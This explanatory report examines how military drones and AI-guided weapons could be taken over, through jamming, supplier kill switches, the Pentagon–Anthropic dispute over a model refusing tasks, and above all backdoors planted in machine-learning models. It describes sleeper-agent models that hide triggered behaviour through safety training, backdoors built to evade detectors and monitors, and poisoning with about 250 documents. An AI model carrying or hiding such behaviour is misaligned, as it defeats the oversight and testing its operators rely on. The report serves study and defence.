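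The programme's researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code using formal methods, which means writing code so that a computer can check a mathematical proof about what the code will do. Such a proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, not just the limited number that ordinary testing tries. The researchers also divided the software into partitions, so that an intruder in one part couldn't move freely into the others.

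The testers had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter from outside, and they failed. DARPA then gave them access to the partition that ran the camera. They couldn't break out of it, either on the ground or in a later flight with two test pilots on board. The pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew. The team that had stolen the keys of an unprotected drone got a similar result with the improved version. Aviation Today reports that attackers might still have interrupted the camera, but they could no longer reach the flight controls or the component that handled encryption and authentication.

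This is strong evidence because the testers started inside the aircraft, with access that a real enemy would first have to gain. The programme also included an attack through a USB stick supposedly compromised during maintenance, one of the more plausible ways to reach a weapon that is rarely online. Still, DARPA was reporting on its own programme, and outsiders can't easily check its statement that nobody has hacked the system since.

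A proof of software correctness also covers only the properties in its specification, and it assumes that the hardware behaves as described. Correct navigation software will still follow a false satellite signal if it is designed to rely on the receiver. The software also cannot detect that a command with a valid code came from someone who stole the key.

The result may also apply less well to weapons that choose targets from images. The Little Bird's camera was not critical, so the researchers could isolate it. In such a weapon, the target-recognition model needs the camera's pictures, so the partition must let them through. An intruder confined to the camera might be unable to reach the flight controls but could still alter the pictures and so influence what the weapon attacks.

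DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. The test office's recent results suggest that many American weapons still lack comparable protection, probably because rewriting old software is slow and expensive. A manufacturer of cheap drones has even less reason to pay for such protection.

AI could help both attackers and defenders. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI models had become much better at breaking into simulated company networks that had no active defenders. Weapons depend on company networks for design, maintenance and updates, though a drone in flight is a very different target. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and perhaps to write proofs like those in HACMS with less effort. But they then have to install the repair in every weapon, and an attacker can act before they finish.

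### Starlink's power to disconnect

A supplier may have power over a weapon without breaking in, because it runs a service the weapon uses, sends it software updates or holds the only stock of spare parts. The clearest example of a supplier using such power in wartime is Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which runs the satellite internet service Starlink.

SpaceX doesn't sell Starlink to Russia, but Russian forces obtained terminals through intermediaries and by early 2026 were mounting some on attack drones. A satellite link lets an operator steer a drone far behind the front and is harder to jam from the ground than an ordinary radio link. In February, SpaceX and the Ukrainian government introduced a list of approved terminals, and unlisted terminals stopped working in Ukraine. Ukrainian units had to register theirs to stay connected. Ukrainian officials said the measure had cut off Russian users,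 and complaints from Russian military bloggers support this.

SpaceX has proved that it can selectively block a weapon's command link, which is different from taking over the weapon. If a drone authenticates its commands with a key that only its owner has, the company carrying those commands can stop them but can't forge new ones. As with jamming, the effect of a disconnection depends on the drone's design.

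Ukraine also depends on the company. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. In July 2025 a software failure interrupted Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian commanders reported losing connections along the front. The outage showed how much a single fault at a supplier could disrupt, even though nobody had attacked the network.

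An enemy can also attack the supplier. On the day of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, hackers broke into the management system of a satellite internet network that the Ukrainian armed forces used and the American company Viasat owned. They disabled tens of thousands of modems. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union blamed Russia. The attack also cut remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines, which were probably not its target. It proved that an outsider can gain some of a supplier's power, although the hackers used that power to disconnect equipment, not to control a weapon.

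### The F-35 "kill switch"

The F-35 is a piloted American fighter, but the fear that its supplier can disable it could apply to any imported weapon. After the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, politicians and commentators in several European countries asked whether Washington could also disable the F-35s it had sold them. The Pentagon office that runs the programme and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, both denied that the aircraft has a kill switch.

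No public evidence contradicts these denials, although most buyers can't verify them because they can't examine all the aircraft's software. But a hidden switch would also endanger the United States, which flies more F-35s than any other country. An enemy who discovered the switch might be able to use it against American pilots.

Suppliers do have slower forms of control. The F-35 needs American spare parts, software updates and mission data files, which help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and missiles. If the United States stopped supplying them, the jets could still take off, but over the following months fewer would be ready to fly, and they would cope less well with new threats. The United States has already used its position in the programme against a partner. In 2019 it expelled Turkey for buying a Russian air defence system and withheld the jets Turkey had ordered.

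In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested that an owner could "jailbreak" an F-35 like a phone, bypassing its software restrictions. He gave no details, and a jailbroken aircraft would still need spare parts. Autonomous weapons could create a similar dependence on suppliers, because their target-recognition models may need retraining whenever the enemy changes its vehicles or camouflage. A supplier could weaken the weapons by withholding those updates, without sending them a command.

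### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its products for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a national security supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The dispute concerns a supplier's power to control military systems that use its products, which nobody has publicly demonstrated.

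Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* describes a 40-page court filing from that month, in which the government argued that Anthropic might disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations if the company felt that the Pentagon was crossing its "red lines". The government also called AI systems "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" in the filing, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US govt says Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military* (2026).

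Anthropic replied in another court filing that it has no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon has deployed. It said it can't see what those models are doing and has no technical way to control them, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports. It added that the Pentagon can test a model before using it.

Shutting down a model remotely is a different power from changing it before delivery. For a remote shutdown, Anthropic would need some connection to the classified systems that run the model. The Pentagon should be able to check whether such a connection exists, but neither side appears to have published evidence that would settle the question. Any company that makes a model can change it before delivery. Testing reduces the risk of harmful changes, but it can miss rare behaviour, including a backdoor planted through the training data.

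A model might also refuse a task because of how its maker trained it, without anyone at the company intervening at the time. This seems close to what worried the appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). An unexpected refusal could lead to deaths, but it is a reliability problem and doesn't let an outsider choose what a weapon does.

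The majority found that the Pentagon had acted reasonably, which is a much weaker conclusion than finding that Anthropic has a switch or would use one. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, had struck down a parallel designation under a different law, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety.

The government's actions leave it unclear how serious it thought the danger was. Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth said the military would stop using Claude immediately, but allowed six months to phase it out to avoid disrupting critical operations. Meanwhile, the administration was moving to deploy Anthropic's newer Mythos model across the federal government, according to Axios. Officials may not have taken the risk of sabotage very seriously, or they may have come to depend on the supplier they distrusted.

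That dependence could matter even if Claude never runs inside a weapon. The military was reportedly using Claude in the war with Iran to help process intelligence and targeting data. Someone who secretly altered such a model might influence which targets people chose, even while the weapons worked as designed. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or anyone else has done this. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering asking the full appeals court to review the decision.

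## Could a backdoor be hidden in a weapon's machine-learning model?

A supplier that can change a model before delivery could plant a backdoor in it, so that a chosen trigger sets off hidden behaviour. Anyone else who gains access to the model or its training data early enough could do the same. Researchers have planted backdoors many times in models that read road signs, write text or move robot arms, and the models still did well on ordinary tests. There appears to be no public case of a backdoor planted in a fielded weapon.

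Planting a backdoor requires earlier access than using an adversarial example, but it lets the attacker choose the trigger and train the model to make a particular mistake.

### What acceptance tests measure

Researchers describe a backdoored model by its clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary inputs it gets right, and its attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. An attacker wants both to be high, and clean accuracy matters because a buyer will reject a model that does badly on ordinary inputs.

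Suppose the navy tests the strike drone's model for recognising radar vehicles on 10,000 photographs, and the model labels 95 percent of them correctly. That percentage is its clean accuracy. Suppose also that a certain pattern on a vehicle's roof makes the model label the vehicle a civilian lorry 90 percent of the time, which is the attack success rate. The navy learns only the clean accuracy, because none of its photographs contains the pattern.

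Testing the model on more photographs hardly helps. If the pattern turned up by chance in one picture in a million, a test with 10,000 pictures would have about a 1 percent chance of including it. Even if it were included, the resulting error would be one among about 500 ordinary ones. Testers also can't easily search for the pattern, since they don't know whether it is a shape, a colour, an object or some combination.

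### Points of entry

An attacker could plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data, an existing model that the developer reuses or a later update, or by recruiting someone at a contractor. Armed forces would struggle to block all of these routes. Good labelled data is scarce, as *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) points out, so a military developer may have to use openly available data or adapt somebody else's model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) add in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that no single organisation can practically vet all this outside material.

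One simple way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with a model that others will reuse. *BEAT* (2025) describes a scenario in which users download such a model because it performs well on standard tasks. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers an attacker who instead tampers with the environment where developers record their training examples. Drones that learn from combat footage could face a similar risk, since the enemy controls much of what their cameras film.

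*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, an essay from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, describes a compromised engineer as the surest way to plant a backdoor, but also the hardest and riskiest. A model that was clean at delivery may also acquire a backdoor when developers retrain it for an update.

Developers can keep signed records of where a model and its data came from. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), such records improve transparency but don't by themselves establish that a model behaves safely. A signature can prove that nobody has changed a file since it was signed, but not that the file was free of backdoors at that point.

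### Stop signs with stickers

Research on backdoors in image recognition began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used 8,612 pictures to train models that find and classify American road signs. Some of the models would read a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it had a small sticker on it.

A model trained without tampering classified 90.0 percent of ordinary signs correctly. Three tampered models, each with a different sticker as its trigger, classified between 87.1 and 90.2 percent correctly. They misread between 90.3 and 94.2 percent of stop signs with stickers as the sign the attacker had chosen. An attack that aimed for any wrong label succeeded more than 98 percent of the time, so requiring a specific one lowered the success rate only slightly. With adversarial examples, by contrast, making a model detect an object of the attacker's choice has proved much harder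 than making it miss one.

The team added the stickers in these tests digitally to existing pictures. They also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it, and the model labelled it a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence. A single photograph doesn't show how reliably the attack would work in the field.

Gu and colleagues then retrained a tampered model on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. It classified 74.9 percent of signs correctly without the sticker and 61.6 percent with it, compared with 72.7 and 70.2 percent for an untampered model retrained in the same way. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, making errors more common but no longer reliably producing one chosen error. The retraining did not change the model's early layers, so more thorough retraining might have removed more of the backdoor. The team could strengthen the surviving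 backdoor, but this also reduced accuracy on ordinary signs, which a buyer might notice.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice, given certain assumptions. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can change an application very slightly so that the model approves it.

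The strength of the result depends on what the buyer can examine. If the buyer can only submit inputs and read the outputs, a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in any model, meaning that the buyer has no feasible way to find even one input on which the tampered model and the original disagree. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of the key can produce.

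A buyer who can also inspect the model's internals and training data is better off, because the proof then covers only two simple types of model: random Fourier features, an older technique, and neural networks with a single hidden layer. For these, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. No efficient program can then tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Target-recognition models usually have many layers, and the proof doesn't cover them.

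Both results assume that the trainer is dishonest and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The mathematical assumption is fairly safe, since much of computer security depends on similar ones. The assumption of a dishonest trainer is stronger for a weapon, because a government may train the model itself or supervise the company that does.

A loan applicant can enter an exact figure, but someone trying to deceive a drone has to work through its camera, where shifts in light and angle would probably spoil the slight, precise change to the image that the proof requires. The proof therefore doesn't show that an enemy could use such a backdoor against a camera-guided weapon, but it does mean that a navy can't treat clean test results as a guarantee that a model from an untrusted trainer is safe.

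Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. A buyer could train the model a little further, but they showed that the backdoors based on signatures can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can help if the buyer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. The trainer could prove mathematically that it followed the agreed procedure, including how it chose random numbers. This would take considerably more computing than training alone, and it is a poor fit for a buyer who hired the trainer for its expertise and has no procedure to specify.

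*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on how well attackers can hide backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training on those examples can teach the model to recognise the trigger, the same training can teach a defender's model to recognise it. The defender needs full access to the tampered model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs with the trigger. Experiments on four language models fitted the theory.

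A navy rarely has such examples before anything has gone wrong, and Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a trigger rather than detecting a backdoor. It would be more useful after an incident, when investigators with enough footage might work out what had triggered the drones. The result also doesn't contradict the earlier proof, in which the trainer uses means other than labels.

### The 250 documents

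An attacker who can reach only the training data has to get enough bad examples into it. Earlier researchers assumed this meant a fixed percentage of the data, which would make very large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

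About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. In the largest models' training text, the roughly 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the total.

The planted behaviour was fairly harmless. When the trigger appeared, the models produced gibberish, which any user would notice. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during training. In smaller experiments, they also planted backdoors that made a model switch from English to German and made models comply with harmful requests they had been refusing. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. The team didn't test whether any of the backdoors planted in early training would survive the full process companies put a model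 through before release.

The figure of 250 applies to these language models and may not hold for a model that recognises tanks. The more general finding is that a large data set may not protect a model by diluting the bad examples. That matters most for developers who collect text or pictures from the public web. A military image collection is likely to be much smaller, but also harder for an outsider to add to.

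### Robots and object detectors

More recent experiments test backdoors that affect physical actions rather than labels or text. In *BEAT*, the tampered model controls an agent that behaves normally until a chosen object, such as a knife, comes into view, and then pursues the attacker's goal. *FlowHijack* (2026) reports a backdoor in simulation and on a real robot arm. Its trigger is the state of an ordinary household object, which would not look out of place to a bystander. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes work in which planted behaviour in a language model carried through to a robot's control commands.

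Reese and colleagues describe a simulation that more closely resembles a weapon moving among other vehicles. A wheeled machine had to reach a target and avoid an obstacle while other objects moved about. The researchers planted a backdoor that made the machine head for the obstacle when those objects moved into certain positions around it, for example by following it. Objects moving at random did not trigger this behaviour. Because the trigger was a movement, checking the scene for suspicious markings would not have revealed it.

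Most experiments of this kind have stayed in simulation. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* that earlier work often assumed the attacker could reliably control what the robot's sensors pick up. That assumption is fragile because real robots commonly combine several kinds of sensor. Their backdoor worked better than earlier ones on a physical TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, without harming the robot's normal performance. However, the test conditions were very different from those a military drone would face in combat.

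Object detectors have more in common with a weapon's target recognition. Research on backdoors in them is still at an early stage, according to *CIS-BA* (2025). Many triggers require editing the image, which limits their real-world use, although other researchers have used a T-shirt as a physical trigger. *BadDet+* (2026) cites findings that artificial triggers transfer poorly to physical objects such as road signs.

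A physical trigger also gives the attacker less control over timing. *FIGhost* (2025) notes that once the trigger is in place, it affects every system that encounters it until someone takes it down. Little public research seems to exist on backdoors in models that identify vehicles from the air, so these findings are only an indirect guide to how well a trigger would work on a drone.

### What TrojAI's detectors achieved

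IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the largest public effort to detect backdoors. Its TrojAI programme began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Research teams received models, some clean and some with backdoors, and built software to tell them apart. Evaluators then ran the software on models withheld from the teams.

The teams mostly relied on two methods. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers, is fast and works best on small models. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that would produce the planted behaviour. If a small, consistent change has that effect on many inputs, the model probably has a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes far more computing but was arguably more successful.

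The table gives the best trigger-inversion results in the final report. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

| Type of model | Year of test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 2020–2021 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Image classification | 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detection | 2022–2023 | 0.93–0.96 |
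| Simulated navigation | 2023 | 1.00 |
| Detection of malicious phone apps | 2023 | 0.99 |
| Detection of malicious network traffic | 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | 2024 | 1.00 |

These are good results, and the object-detection scores are the most encouraging for weapons. But even a detector with a high score can produce mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones, which roughly fits a score of 0.96. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, only about one alarm in 112 would be real. A navy with a dozen models could investigate every alarm, but it would need a way to determine whether each one was real.

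The teams also had help that a navy might lack. They usually received a set of example models, some clean and some tampered with, that resembled the ones in the test. The evaluators gradually reduced this help, and in some later rounds supplied only one model of each kind. A government that controls how its models are trained could make such examples itself, but one that buys a finished drone abroad probably couldn't.

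Detectors also tended to work best on the kind of test their makers had prepared for. Several that did well in one round of image classification did badly in others, although some teams' later versions adapted better. Trigger inversion can fail when the trigger is large, varies from case to case or resembles ordinary data. Clean models also learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which a detector can mistake for a backdoor.

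Backdoors that work less reliably can be harder to find. On question-answering models, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05 with these backdoors. But in a separate test on language models, four detectors that had scored perfectly gave very uneven results on less reliable backdoors, and the worst did little better than guessing. That test included only 12 models with such backdoors, so it shows that detectors can fail but not how often.

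The final report calls large language models a "security crisis", which seems to conflict with the perfect score in the table. The score is probably that high because the tests used fairly simple triggers and small models. The programme didn't cover models with more than seven billion parameters or AI agents that act by themselves. Reese and colleagues expect subtler triggers to be much harder to find.

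A backdoor that has been found still has to be removed, and Reese and colleagues report that current repairs can reduce the danger but can't guarantee that nothing remains. A navy with a suspect model may have to choose between accepting that uncertainty and paying for a new model.

### Watching the model at work

A navy could also monitor a model while it runs. The detector in *TMT* (2026) learns what a robot-control model's internal activity looks like during normal operation and raises an alarm when that activity changes. In tests of three backdoors on unfamiliar tasks, it caught 100, 83 and 74 percent of triggered runs and raised false alarms in 0.6, 8.6 and 0 percent of clean runs, respectively. On a real robot arm, it caught every triggered run with no false alarms.

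The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need access to the model's internals and a set of runs known to be clean. Government engineers might have both, but a foreign customer might have neither. The false alarms could also be a problem for a weapon. At a rate of 8.6 percent, about one clean run in twelve would set off a false alarm, and the drone would have to respond each time, for example by turning back or asking an operator who may be out of reach.

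After the same researchers retrained backdoored models, the models succeeded at their tasks in over 92 percent of runs with the trigger present, and performed almost as well as before when it was absent. However, the retraining used matching scenes with and without the trigger, so a defender would have to find the trigger first.

Attackers can also adapt to detectors. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes backdoors that cut one detector's catch rate from 96–98 percent to 1–18 percent, although the backdoors worked only 63 to 71 percent of the time. A detector's published success rate is therefore best read as its performance against attackers who hadn't prepared for it.

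### From the laboratory to a fielded weapon

An attacker would have to reach the right data, model or engineer, perhaps years before the weapon flies, and the tampered model would then have to end up in that weapon. The Lieber Institute notes that layered defences make a poisoning campaign difficult to sustain. The attacker's task is probably easiest when a developer builds on a public model, which makers of cheap drones have good reason to do.

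The planted behaviour would also have to survive any later changes the developer made to the model, and an attacker couldn't count on that. Retraining weakened the road-sign backdoor, and training on clean text weakened the language switch. But *Agents of Chaos* cites studies in which backdoors persisted after developers adapted a model to new tasks. Reese and colleagues describe "sleeper agent" language models whose planted behaviour survived standard safety training. Training meant to expose the behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

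The trigger has to work outdoors, despite the same problems with weather, viewing angle and thermal cameras that printed patches face. It must also be rare enough that it doesn't appear by accident during the owner's exercises. An attacker trying to protect its own vehicles can put the trigger where it wants on them. Making a drone strike a passenger ferry would be harder, because someone would have to mark the ferry without its crew noticing.

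The attacker would often have to do all this without testing the trigger on the finished weapon. Capturing one intact could make testing possible, because its model would still be on board.

A patient state with agents inside a supplier could overcome any of these obstacles, but together they make a backdoor a much less dependable way to stop a drone than jamming. However, a backdoor needs no radio signal and could affect a weapon that has no command link.

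The published discussion of military backdoors is hypothetical. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a drone that would work normally until it identified a marker on the battlefield, then malfunction or fail to engage. Reese and colleagues likewise say battlefield deaths could happen once armed forces rely more on AI.

The lack of a public case is only weak reassurance, because a triggered backdoor might look like an ordinary recognition error. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that armed forces lack effective ways to assess deployed AI systems for weaknesses such as data poisoning. The Lieber Institute essay argues that the United States should develop its own poisoning strategies to keep its advantage, and calls a well-hidden backdoor in an adversary's model "the ultimate goal". It also warns that adversaries could retaliate in kind.

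## Does more autonomy make takeover harder or easier?

More autonomy protects a weapon against some attacks and exposes it to others. If a weapon has no command link, an opponent can't jam the link or send forged orders over it. But the owner can't recall the weapon either, and the onboard software that replaces the pilot relies on sensors and models that an opponent might deceive.

### From radio to onboard guidance

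Ukrainian frontline operators interviewed for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* said that small piloted strike drones typically succeed in only about 10 to 15 percent of missions. Even highly skilled pilots succeed in only 30 to 50 percent. Jamming is one reason, along with pilot error, moving targets, and hills or buildings that block the radio signal. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, quotes a Ukrainian trainer who looks for gaps in the frequencies that Russian jammers cover and tells pilots which ones still work.

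Some Russian jammers protect only the 200 to 300 metres around a valuable object. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so software that steers it for those seconds can defeat the jammer. In the systems CSIS describes, the pilot finds the target and locks on to it from outside the jammed zone, and the software then flies the final approach.

In 2024 Ukraine ordered 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of the total. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The same article said that AI-guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remotely controlled ones. According to the war-reporting site Trench Art, large-scale use of AI targeting began in 2025 for short-range drones and in 2026 for mid-range ones.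 In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot said that a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent tank would have been impossible without AI targeting.

The higher hit rate reflects more than resistance to jamming, because the software also corrects for pilot error and moving targets. Not every product works as well. In June 2025, five companies tested prototype drones and radios under jamming in a US military trial in Alaska. Several at first struggled to hold targets and follow routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was immature (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*).

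Other Ukrainian units have kept human pilots despite jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. These now make up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). So jamming doesn't force an army to remove people from control, at least where a cable can reach, though a strike 200 km away is too far for one.

### Four designs compared

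| | Piloted by radio | Piloted by cable | Autonomous in the final approach | Autonomous throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target? | The pilot | The pilot | The pilot, before lock-on | Onboard software, within a mission that people set |
| Can an opponent jam the link? | Yes | Not from a distance | Yes, but with little effect after lock-on | There is no link |
| Can an opponent forge commands? | Yes, if the link is poorly protected | Only by reaching the cable or the equipment at either end | Mainly before lock-on | Not in flight |
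| Can the owner call off the attack? | While the link works | Until the cable breaks | Before lock-on, and perhaps afterwards | No, unless the designer adds an abort function |
| What can a misleading image do? | Fool the pilot | Fool the pilot | Fool the pilot, or break or shift the lock | Determine what the weapon attacks |

With the third design, the owner gives up very little ability to recall the weapon. If the software takes control 11 seconds before impact, the owner is unlikely to learn anything in that time that would justify calling off the attack. A weapon of the fourth design might fly for two hours after the last human decision, which is long enough for a ceasefire to begin or a bus to stop beside the target. Losing the link therefore matters more when more can change before impact.

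In June 2026, operators still flew most Ukrainian drones by hand until the last stretch of the flight, and the military probably did not want full autonomy, according to Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*. However, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukraine tested drones around mid-2024 that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia's V2U is probably fully autonomous, partly because Ukrainian specialists found that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them.

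The best-documented case is a Russian Molniya drone that killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software would pick a final target such as a propane tank. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones in this attack had no antennas for contacting an operator. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone that killed the three people failed to get round a building and exploded short of its target. The account comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts, although New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones.

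There is no sign that anyone tampered with the drone, but once it was in the air, neither side could have stopped it by radio.

Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the drone's computer was not encrypted and that investigators could still read the object-recognition code in the wreckage. A captured autonomous drone may contain the whole model, while a piloted one contains little information about how its pilot chooses targets. Having the model would help an opponent design decoys or markings to mislead other drones that use it. The printed patches described earlier worked mostly when their designers had full knowledge of the detector. Encryption makes the model harder to extract, but the drone must carry the means to decrypt it because it has to do so in flight without help.

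### One flaw in a hundred drones

Drones that run the same software can all fail for the same reason. Suppose instead that a navy launches 100 drones, each with an independent 1 percent chance of compromise. It would lose one on average. It has about a 37 percent chance of losing none, and the chance of losing ten or more is below one in ten million. The chance of losing all 100 is 0.01 to the 100th power, which is effectively zero.

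Now suppose instead that all 100 share one flaw, and there is a 1 percent chance that an opponent exploits it. The expected loss is still one drone, but the navy will lose either none or all of them. Splitting the fleet into different designs, each with its own 1 percent risk, gives results in between:

| Fleet of 100 | Expected loss | Chance of losing any | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|
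| Independent risks | 1 | 63% | Practically zero |
| One shared flaw | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Two designs, 50 drones each | 1 | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Four designs, 25 drones each | 1 | 4% | 1 in 100 million |

Which fleet is safer depends on what the navy fears. The shared flaw is much worse if the navy needs most of its drones to get through. If it mainly fears that a single compromised drone might hit a neutral ferry, the shared flaw is better on these numbers, because nothing goes wrong 99 times out of 100, though a failure could involve 100 drones at once.

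The example also assumes that the risk stays at 1 percent. In practice, a flaw shared by every drone is worth far more to an opponent than a flaw in one, so the opponent will work harder to find it. But the owner can concentrate its defences on one program, and might afford mathematical proofs like those in HACMS if it only needs them once.

Real fleets are already much larger than this. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance developed by a single American company. A flaw in the guidance could affect thousands of weapons, although there is no public evidence that an opponent has exploited one.

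An opponent might be able to take a whole fleet out of service by compromising a single weapon. UNIDIR warned that if one subverted weapon hit the wrong target, its owner might ground every weapon of that class while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an attack.

### Diversity, updates and swarms

Buying several designs makes a total failure less likely, but each design needs its own training data, tests, updates and spare parts. The security budget also has to cover more designs. If splitting it between two designs doubled the risk to each from 1 to 2 percent, the expected loss would rise from one drone to two, although the chance of losing all 100 would still be only 1 in 2,500. UNIDIR adds that weapons with different software are harder to make work together, and that their algorithms may interact in unforeseen ways.

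Different-looking drones may also contain the same parts. Ukrainian firms sell guidance modules that fit many types of drone. Investigators found Nvidia's Jetson Orin computer in the Molniya and in a Russian cruise missile, and the German company Quantum Systems uses the same family of computers in reconnaissance drones it supplies to Ukraine. A flaw in such a component could affect weapons on both sides of the war. An owner who wants real diversity therefore has to check the chips, third-party code libraries and training data as well as the airframes.

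An owner can fix a flaw throughout a fleet by sending every drone the same update. Such updates are hard to avoid for weapons that recognise targets. Ukrainian engineers, for example, frequently retrain their models to cope with new decoys and camouflage. But an intruder who tampers with an update can put a flaw into every drone that receives it. The owner can reduce this risk by trying each update on a few drones first, but the other drones then keep their old flaws for longer, and a backdoor would go unnoticed if its trigger didn't appear during the trial.

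A drone that is out of contact can't receive a repair. UNIDIR raised this problem for weapons that stay deployed for long periods, because an opponent has more time to find a flaw and the owner may be unable to fix it, recall the weapon or shut it down. It also asked how operators would know whether such a weapon was still working properly.

Swarms, in which drones exchange information and divide up tasks, can either limit a compromise or spread it. If an opponent disables one drone, another can take on its task. But if the drones act on one another's reports without checking them, one compromised drone could cause errors across the swarm. Each drone could check the reports against its own sensor data, but this would take more computing and slow its reactions.

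Drone swarms are discussed more than the evidence warrants. Bondar found no public evidence that the swarms promised by the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt had reached the battlefield. The V2U drones, however, appear to coordinate in groups using visual markings. This means there is no radio link between them to jam, but an opponent can also see the markings and might imitate them.

### Abort functions and operating limits

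States disagree about whether the law should require weapons to stay controllable, but owners have practical reasons to want a way to stop them. One option is a receiver that accepts only an abort order. An outsider who forged that order could stop the weapon but not choose its target.

The designer has to decide what the weapon does if no signal arrives. If it carries on, an opponent can jam the receiver to prevent a recall. If it needs repeated permission to continue, jamming will end the attack. Requiring permission is safer for bystanders, but it removes most of the resistance to jamming that autonomy was meant to provide.

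Attackers can also target the abort function. As with a shared encryption key, one stolen code could disable every drone that accepts it. If aborting makes the drone crash or explode, an outsider who triggers it also gains some control over where the wreckage falls. Abort functions can also go off by mistake. If 2 percent of flights ended in a false abort, the navy would lose two drones in every hundred, twice the expected loss from compromise in the example.

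Time limits are harder to attack, because a timer inside the weapon needs no outside signal. Suppose a drone flies at 180 km/h towards a target 360 km away, so it should arrive in two hours. If it disarms after two hours and five minutes, it can fly at most 15 km too far while armed. But a headwind of 18 km/h would slow it to 162 km/h, and it would disarm more than 20 km short of the target. Setting the timer to two hours and 15 minutes would let it reach the target in that headwind, but would also let it fly up to 45 km too far in calm air.

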